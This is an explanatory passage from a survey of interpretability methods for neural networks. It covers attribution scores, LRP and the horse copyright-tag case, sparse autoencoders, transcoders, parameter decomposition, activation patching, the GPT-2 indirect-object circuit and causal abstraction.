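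The baseline matters as much as the axioms. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. For Shapley values, the analyst must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing a feature with a reference value, averaging over such values, and averaging only over values that fit the features still present. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the model uses only the first. Replacement gives the second feature no credit, while averaging over fitting values gives it half, because knowing it reveals the first. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want every published heat map to come with a statement of the choices behind it. Methods often disagree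 in practice, and impossibility results show that no method can meet every reasonable demand.

### What the scores are good for

A ship detector may rely on the sails in one photograph and the wheelhouse in another, and only an explanation of the individual decision shows which. Contribution scores that add up also have a unit of measurement. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of insurance premiums, where a customer may want to know how much each item adds to the price. Analysts can also sum the scores over groups of pixels, for example those inside and those outside an object's outline, to measure how far a classifier relies on the background.

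The backward methods are also fast. In a test by Samek and colleagues on the image classifier VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering up one patch of the image at a time. All three found pixels whose removal lowered the output much faster than removing random ones. With integrated gradients, the output dropped steeply and then levelled off, in one case while the dog in the picture still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, count this against integrated gradients, but it could equally mean that the method correctly found pixels to which the network is oversensitive.

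### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known discovery made with LRP concerns a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network. This kind of classifier summarises the statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to the summary. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared one with a deep network. On the horse images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark, the two had almost the same average precision, 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector model.

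The network's heat map placed the relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's placed almost all of it in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. Its heat maps averaged over a random sample of horse images showed the same concentration in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag from an image, the Fisher vector model's heat map changed completely, while the network's hardly changed.

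Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* that about a fifth of the horse images carried the tag. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

These tests are interventions, and the proof depends on them. The heat maps were a considerable help because they showed the researchers where to intervene, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The case is weaker evidence for LRP's exact numbers, because any method that marked the corner would have led to the same discovery.

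Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them to a common size and had an algorithm group similar ones. For the Fisher vector model's horse images, the algorithm found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The method also revealed a flaw in the deep network that manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make images square, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

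### Versions for transformers

LRP's original rules suit layers that add up inputs with fixed weights. In a transformer, attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to split the product between them. Several recent papers adopt AttnLRP, a set of rules for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules to score individual tokens in models that handle both text and images. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to score neurons instead of inputs, to look for neurons that serve a particular language.

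*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the mistakes of language models on realistic benchmarks. It decomposes a difference between logits and traces it back through every layer to the input tokens. According to the paper, AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation in return for more faithful scores. This is a significant concession because conservation was the defining property of LRP in 2015, and scores that no longer add up exactly to the output are harder to read as shares of it.

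Other work tries to make the methods easier to apply. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), runs on the record of elementary operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so it isn't tied to one architecture. *LIG* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to the individual layers of a transformer. Researchers are still studying how well contribution scores match the effect of removing an input, for instance in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025).

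## The case for decomposing activations and weights into parts

Contribution scores divide a prediction among pixels or words, but they don't explain the steps between input and prediction. Explaining those steps requires dividing the network itself into parts, and its units are the obvious candidates. A list of what every unit computes would be perfectly accurate, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it would be needlessly long and that many of its entries would mix unrelated things, as the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 does. Attention heads and layers have a similar problem, because a single computation can span several of them.

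### Superposition

A common explanation for mixed units is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible because a feature needs only a direction, not a unit of its own. Take a layer with two units whose activations can be negative, as in the residual stream. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

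| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can read a feature by multiplying the activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the products and applying ReLU. When only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. Two units can therefore carry three features without error if only one is present at a time. When A and B are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out and each reads as 0. So superposition works well for features that rarely occur together.

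Unit 1 rises with A and falls with B and C, so no single label fits it. The features are still there, but the analyst has to find their directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions in recorded activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

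c = ReLU(Wₑ·a + bₑ)

â = Dᵀ·c + b_d

Here, a is the list of activations of one layer. The encoder turns a into a code c, with one number for each entry in the dictionary D. Each entry is a vector of length 1, and the decoder adds up the entries, weighted by the numbers in c, to produce â, a reconstruction of a. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. For one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with a residual stream of 768 numbers, Braun and colleagues used 46,080 entries.

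Training adjusts the weights Wₑ, the dictionary and the constants bₑ and b_d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + φ·Σ|cᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises active entries so that only a few are active for any one input. The analyst sets the balance between the two with φ. Without the sparsity term, many different dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, and a typical entry would be as mixed as a unit.

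The sparsity term also makes the active entries too weak. If feature A is present with strength 1 and φ is 0.2, the loss (1 − c)² + 0.2·c is lowest at c = 0.9. The TopK variant avoids this by training only on the reconstruction error. Its encoder enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest numbers in the code and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more entries than a simple one.

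The entries come without names. To name one, an analyst collects inputs that activate it and looks for what they have in common, as with the strongest examples of a unit. There are usually too many entries for people to label, so language models do most of the labelling. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 30 passages in which a given part of the weights was active, with statistics on the tokens involved, and asked for a label of eight words. Some labels left out the main pattern. For example, two parts were mostly active just after the first token of a text, but their labels didn't mention position.

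Intruder detection tests whether an entry's examples belong together. A language model receives several passages that activate the entry and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. With five passages in total, random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately and still miss what the network uses, because a pattern may account for much of the activations but barely affect the output. Braun and colleagues tested this by training some autoencoders "end to end", inserting the reconstruction into GPT-2 small and training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output probabilities. For a similar loss of performance, a standard autoencoder needed 69 active entries per token and an end-to-end one needed 28. The standard dictionary therefore used much of its capacity for patterns that mattered little to the output. But the end-to-end version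 also changed the activations in later layers much more, so the model may have reached the same output by a different route. Adding a penalty for such changes largely prevented them, and the autoencoder then needed 37 entries.

Feature splitting is a more fundamental difficulty. When the analyst enlarges the dictionary, a broad entry tends to split into several narrower ones. In the extreme case, every training example could have its own entry, and the dictionary would describe the data instead of the network. The list of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chose.

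### Transcoders

An autoencoder shows what is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but it receives the input of an MLP block and has to produce the block's output:

‖MLP(a) − t(a)‖² + a sparsity term or a TopK limit

Here t(a) is the transcoder's output. Each entry now reads one direction from the block's input and writes another to the output. An analyst can therefore trace how entries in one layer activate entries in later ones, and draw the result as an attribution graph. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while an entry in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to all later layers.

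Bushnaq and colleagues object that using a transcoder replaces the network with an approximation. A transcoder is a wider network with different weights, and it can match the original block's outputs while computing them differently. An engineer who understood the transcoder perfectly still wouldn't know which of the original weights to change, or how the original network would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

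Defenders can reply that an approximation is useful if it makes correct predictions, which researchers can test on the original network. This is a fair answer for a claim about one feature, which an experiment can confirm or refute, but it is weaker for a claim about the whole computation, because small errors in each layer can add up. Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq, Braun and their co-author Lee Sharkey work, argues for studying the weights as well, since reading activations doesn't by itself explain the computations that produced them.

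### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition writes the network's own weights as a sum of components. Many sums are possible, so the method needs criteria for a good one. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list four:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. Components that an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
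3. Each component is as simple as possible.
4. Each input needs as few components as possible.

The words "in any combination" are important because a decomposition can contain artefacts that cancel each other out. Suppose an analyst splits a single weight of 1 into the parts 1, 5 and −5. The sum is correct, and removing the last two parts together changes nothing, so they seem unnecessary. But removing only −5 raises the weight to 6. An analyst who only removed the two parts together would not discover that they are artefacts.

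Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the analyst invents a separate component for each training text, chosen so that it alone produces the right output, and then adds one last component to make the sum correct. This decomposition is only a lookup table, but it passes any test that removes all unneeded components at once. The stricter test rejects it because leaving some of the other components on would spoil the output. The stricter test also lets analysts combine explanations. If one set of components explains one text and another set explains a second, the two sets together should give the right output for both.

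**Attribution-based parameter decomposition**, the first version, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component is a full set of weights for the network. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's contribution, keeps the k components that contribute most, and trains them to reproduce the original output on their own. A further penalty favours components of low rank, whose matrices read and write few independent directions. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But every component takes as much memory as the network, the analyst has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

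**Stochastic parameter decomposition** removes these obstacles. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into parts of rank one:

W ≈ Σ u_c·v_cᵀ

Part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An auxiliary network predicts the importance g_c of each part for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by

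m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on. A part with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. Training adjusts the parts and the auxiliary network together to minimise three things: the gap between the sum of the parts and W, the change in the network's output after the random ablations, and the sum of g_cᵖ over all parts, where p is a positive exponent. The last term pushes importance towards zero, and the output term pushes it back up wherever the network needs a part. The method solved the earlier toy models and two harder ones.

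**Adversarial parameter decomposition** is the 2026 version. It keeps the random ablations and adds deliberately harmful ones, using gradient ascent to find the values of r_c that change the output most. Random ablations alone are not enough. Suppose a weight contains 50 unneeded parts of +0.1 and 50 of −0.1. Scaling each by a random number typically shifts the weight by about 0.3, but removing only the negative parts shifts it by 5. Random sampling would almost never find that combination. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial search, then used the search to find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing.

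The difference also affects conclusions about individual predictions. Given the text "< u , v", the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the parts that write the output of attention in layer 1 lowered this probability to 0.015. In a reduced model containing only the parts marked as important, removing the same parts left the probability near 1, wrongly suggesting that they play no role. With adversarial ablations, the reduced model also failed without those parts.

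Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it would be too strict to require complete resistance to such a search. In a network with superposition, inactive features cause slight interference that normally averages out. The search could remove only the interference of one sign, so that the rest no longer averages out. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search find a single set of ablations that does damage across a whole batch of texts. It is still an open question how much resistance is enough.

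The 2026 version also adds a penalty for each part that rises slightly faster than how often inputs need it. A part needed half the time therefore gets a larger penalty than two parts each needed a quarter of the time combined, which discourages parts that combine two unrelated jobs.

### A language model of 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks, but not the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were in use after training, and each token needed an average of 205.

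With all parts switched on, the model's prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the needed parts, it rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The sum of the parts therefore matches the original almost exactly, but the short explanation of any one prediction is still an approximation. It is also fragile under adversarial search. After 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, by which point the output had collapsed.

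To compare adversarial decomposition with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks at once. At equal sparsity, the decomposition raised the prediction error less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, whether the researchers measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per block or active parameters. But they had trained the decomposition on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each block. When they also trained the transcoders on the final output, the decomposition no longer did better. Some transcoders then raised the error by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition.

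However, these transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. They raised the error by 0.18 when given the original model's activations, but transcoders trained the same way raised it by about 3 when given activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. This is the best evidence for the objection to approximations, because a faithful copy of each block should work with either kind of input. It applies less strongly to transcoders trained on one block at a time, which raised the error by 0.13 to 0.19 when used alone and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

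The clearest difference was in feature splitting. When the researchers gave the decomposition eight times as many available parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than before. Transcoders used nearly every entry they had. When their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, 57 per cent of the entries in the smaller per-layer version matched more than one entry in the larger, compared with 2.7 per cent for the decomposition. Although the number of parts is stable, runs with different random seeds still find partly different ones.

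In intruder detection, the parts did about as well as standard transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored positions where a part's importance was below 0.1.

### What the parts make possible

Advocates value this kind of decomposition because it covers attention as well as MLP blocks. In the four-layer model, one attention head most obviously attends to the previous token, but other heads do it too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to a pair of parts that extends across the heads. One part helps compute each position's query, and the other helps compute the keys that the query is compared with. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. A head-by-head analysis would have described the same computation several times. However, one of the researchers grants, in the comments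 on the LessWrong announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

Decomposition can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for, because the analyst chooses the data but not the behaviour to explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same four-layer model only with respect to CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. They found a part that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, a distinction few people would have thought to test for.

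The third advantage is that an engineer can edit a part directly, because each part is a piece of the actual weights. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA did better than the edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable case. The experiment shows that an engineer can make such an edit from an understanding of the part, but not that this is the best way to do it.

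Edits of memorised facts also support decomposition. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a few sentences cover only a small range of possible activations, so the parts are arbitrary outside that range. Their own method also trains on ordinary text, where a catch-all component holds everything not needed for the chosen sentences.

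One test of decomposition used a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for these two Python libraries. Removing a few parts erased either completion and left other predictions almost unchanged. Swapping the output directions of matching parts made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the decomposition isn't trained to make such swaps work. The test covered only two pairs of parts, though both swaps succeeded. Short memorised phrases are also an easy target, and the model is only about the size of GPT-2 small.

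The LessWrong announcement describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A test by another group, reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), casts doubt on this. The group applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three models. In intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.20, the method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. The group's own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. When they removed parts chosen to affect a particular feature of Qwen-3-8B, their method was 6.7 times as precise as removing random parts, while the adversarial method was no more precise than random removal.

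Cao and colleagues were testing the adversarial method as a competitor to their own, and it is sensitive to settings that its developers tune for each model. Even so, nobody has yet shown that it yields readable parts in a model of that size. Cao and colleagues' method uses a single sparse code both to rebuild activations and to switch parts of the weights on and off. They show that a transcoder is a special case of this design, so decomposing activations and decomposing weights are less distinct than they seem. But they don't require the parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination. The resulting parts are easier to read but again only approximate the matrix they explain.

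## The case for causal intervention

Much of the best evidence for decomposition came from experiments in which researchers removed or swapped parts of a network and measured what changed. Causal intervention uses such experiments as its main method.

### A network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network already has this form, because its activations are the variables, and its weights and non-linear functions define the rules. An intervention replaces one rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

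Scientists who study people or economies can set very few variables, and they can't observe the same case under two conditions at once. They can't see, for example, how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B instead. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that networks avoid this problem, because an analyst can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds that every internal value can be inspected, and that the hard part is finding regularities simple enough to understand among so many variables.

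Pearl's ladder of causation has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association is written p(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which x happens to occur. Intervention is written p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x. A counterfactual is what y would have been, in a case that has already happened, if x had been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example of each: what a symptom tells us about a disease, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

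In the small network from the first section, questions about x2 on the three rungs have different answers. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), equally often, with outputs 0 and 2. Among inputs where x2 is 0, the average output is 0. If an analyst sets x2 to 0 on every input, the average is 0.5, because (1,1) becomes (1,0), where y = 1. For the input (1,1), the output would have been 1 instead of 2 if x2 had been 0. The analyst couldn't work out the last two figures from the data alone, because x1 and x2 are equal in every input. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states the general rule that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one.

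*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models that refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, an analyst can conclude only that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts, though they may not be *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable. This seems to contradict Vig and colleagues, but the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because anyone can rerun a prompt with one activation changed, while the question "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't specify which activation to change.

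### How much of an effect passes through one component

A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has an effect of its own. Causal mediation analysis separates the two routes. In a network, an internal component takes the place of the aspirin as the mediator. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write Y(x, m) for the output measure when the input is x and the mediator has the value m. If M(x) is the value the mediator normally takes on x, and x′ is the counterfactual input, then

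total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The indirect effect is measured by keeping the input the same and changing only the mediator. In the small network, the earlier patch of h1 from (1,0) into the run on (1,1) had an indirect effect of −2. The total effect is −1 and the direct effect is +1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the last layer adds its inputs, but this isn't guaranteed in most networks.

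Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Because such ratios vary widely between prompts, they divided each change by the original ratio, for a total effect of about 93 here. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man".

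Vig et al. (2020) studied attention heads by changing "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a model with random weights. The heads' separate effects added up to within 11.3 per cent of their joint effect, so the heads acted largely independently.

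### Activation patching

Activation patching measures an indirect effect of this kind. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the analyst records its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the analyst records the output.
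3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but one component receives its activation from the clean run.

If the patched run makes "Paris" more likely, the component matters for producing that answer. The usual score is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD, the logit difference, is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that patching fully restores the clean behaviour. Scores outside this range are possible. In the small network, with (1,1) as the clean input, (1,0) as the corrupted one and y as the measure, restoring h1 scores 2 and restoring h2 scores −1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

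An analyst can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not mirror images. Restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while removing it tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Suppose a component C receives signals from A and B:

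| Experiment | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the clean run | output changes | no change |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | no change | output recovers |

An analyst who patches in only one direction can miss important components. A late component can also be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole circuit, because it already contains the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring a single late neuron brings the answer back, although this neuron depends on an earlier head that copies "Nobel".

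The replacement value matters as much as the direction. Zero is the simplest choice but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Using the average over a set of reference prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they share. Resampling, which takes the activation from another prompt, lets the analyst choose what to change. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", an analyst can patch in activations from an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, or from "The Louvre is in" to find where it represents the landmark. However, resampling does not reveal components that respond identically to both prompts.

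Some researchers instead corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can change the conclusions. When they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak in the MLP blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping the landmark. In another task, noise made a helpful attention head look harmful. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal range, and they recommend using realistic prompts instead.

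### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit traced by hand comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave a language model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

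GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent on the same task, probably because it compares the right name with every possible word, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which sends a replacement activation only along direct paths to a chosen target, whereas ordinary patching affects everything downstream of a component. They took the replacements from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but leave no right answer.

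The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit of the correct name. These "name movers" attend mostly to that name and copy it. When the researchers fed them the representation of a name, their output ranked that name among the five most likely tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the "negative name movers", make the name they attend to less likely.

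The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into their queries revealed four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8. With these heads patched, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that are active at the second "John". Some of these, the "duplicate token" heads, attend directly to the first "John". Others, the "induction" heads, find it using "previous token" heads, which record at each position which token came before. Altering only the position signal in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads therefore pass on mainly the position where the repeated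 name first appeared, rather than the name itself.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight "backup name movers" took over. Including these backups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness:** When they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference.
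- **Completeness:** Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.
- **Minimality:** For every head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

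Faithfulness alone would have been a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full model's performance as the larger circuit did, but failed the completeness test much more easily.

Because the model appeared to discard repeated names, the researchers also predicted that repeating the right name would cause errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Their account explains how attention heads move information about names but leaves out the MLP blocks, and the model can't do the task when all of these except the first are removed.

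### Finding circuits automatically

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide this kind of work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. They decide whether to treat the network as a graph of heads, MLP blocks or individual neurons. Then they patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The algorithm ACDC automates the last step:

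1. Start with the complete graph, and take the component nearest the output.
2. On one of its incoming edges, replace the value with the one from a corrupted prompt.
3. If this raises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original output by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently.
4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move to the next component back.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the result depends on the threshold, the corrupted prompts and, in one case, the order in which it tries the edges. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts and perfectly when it replaced them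 with zeros, so the usual advice against zeros has exceptions.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient to estimate the effect of each patch:

effect of patching e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation on an edge, L is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges.

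The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. At (1,1) in the small network, the slope of y with respect to x2 is 2, so the formula predicts that setting x2 to zero lowers y by 2. The true drop is 1, because h2 switches on halfway. Averaging the slope over the path from x2 = 1 to x2 = 0 gives the correct result. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a variant called EAP-IG, which applies this idea by combining attribution patching with integrated gradients.

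In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Still, keeping the edges with the highest estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This suggests that a rough estimate can be good enough for ranking edges, but the known circuits are themselves imperfect, as Syed and colleagues note, so agreement with them is limited evidence. They suggest running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

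Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to non-linear steps later in the network rather than to the patched component. They correct the estimate by adding ½·δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82 per cent. Their error bounds assume a smooth network. In the small ReLU network, the slope is constant around (1,1), so a one-step correction would be zero and the error would remain.

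Better estimates don't by themselves make circuits stable: Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings can produce very different ones.

### Testing a simpler model of the network

Finding the components that matter does not show what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about that computation. The analyst writes a simple high-level model, matches its variables to places in the network, and checks whether corresponding interventions have the same effects in both.

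Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The high-level model computes x + y, then adds z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores x + y at a certain location. For the input (1,2,3), the high-level model outputs 6. Replacing its intermediate sum with the one from (4,5,6) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The analyst then runs the network on (1,2,3), replaces the activation at the chosen location with the one from (4,5,6), and checks whether the output is also 12. This swap is an interchange intervention. If the network and the high-level model agree for every pair of inputs, the location has the same causal role as the intermediate sum.

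In practice the match is partial. Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "some" and "no". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for an LSTM, an older type of network.

The high-level model works out how matching phrases relate and combines the results step by step. For each step, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs, tried every swap, and looked for the largest group within which all swaps gave the predicted answer. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every step, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. This supports the view that BERT succeeded by partly learning the stepwise procedure, although the explanation holds only for the sentence pairs in these groups.

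*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) also describes a network that gets every answer right but fails the test when its internal values are swapped. A failure may only mean that the analyst chose the wrong location, since a variable can be spread over many units. For such variables, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes translating the activations into new coordinates, making the swap there, and translating back.

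### Changing the input

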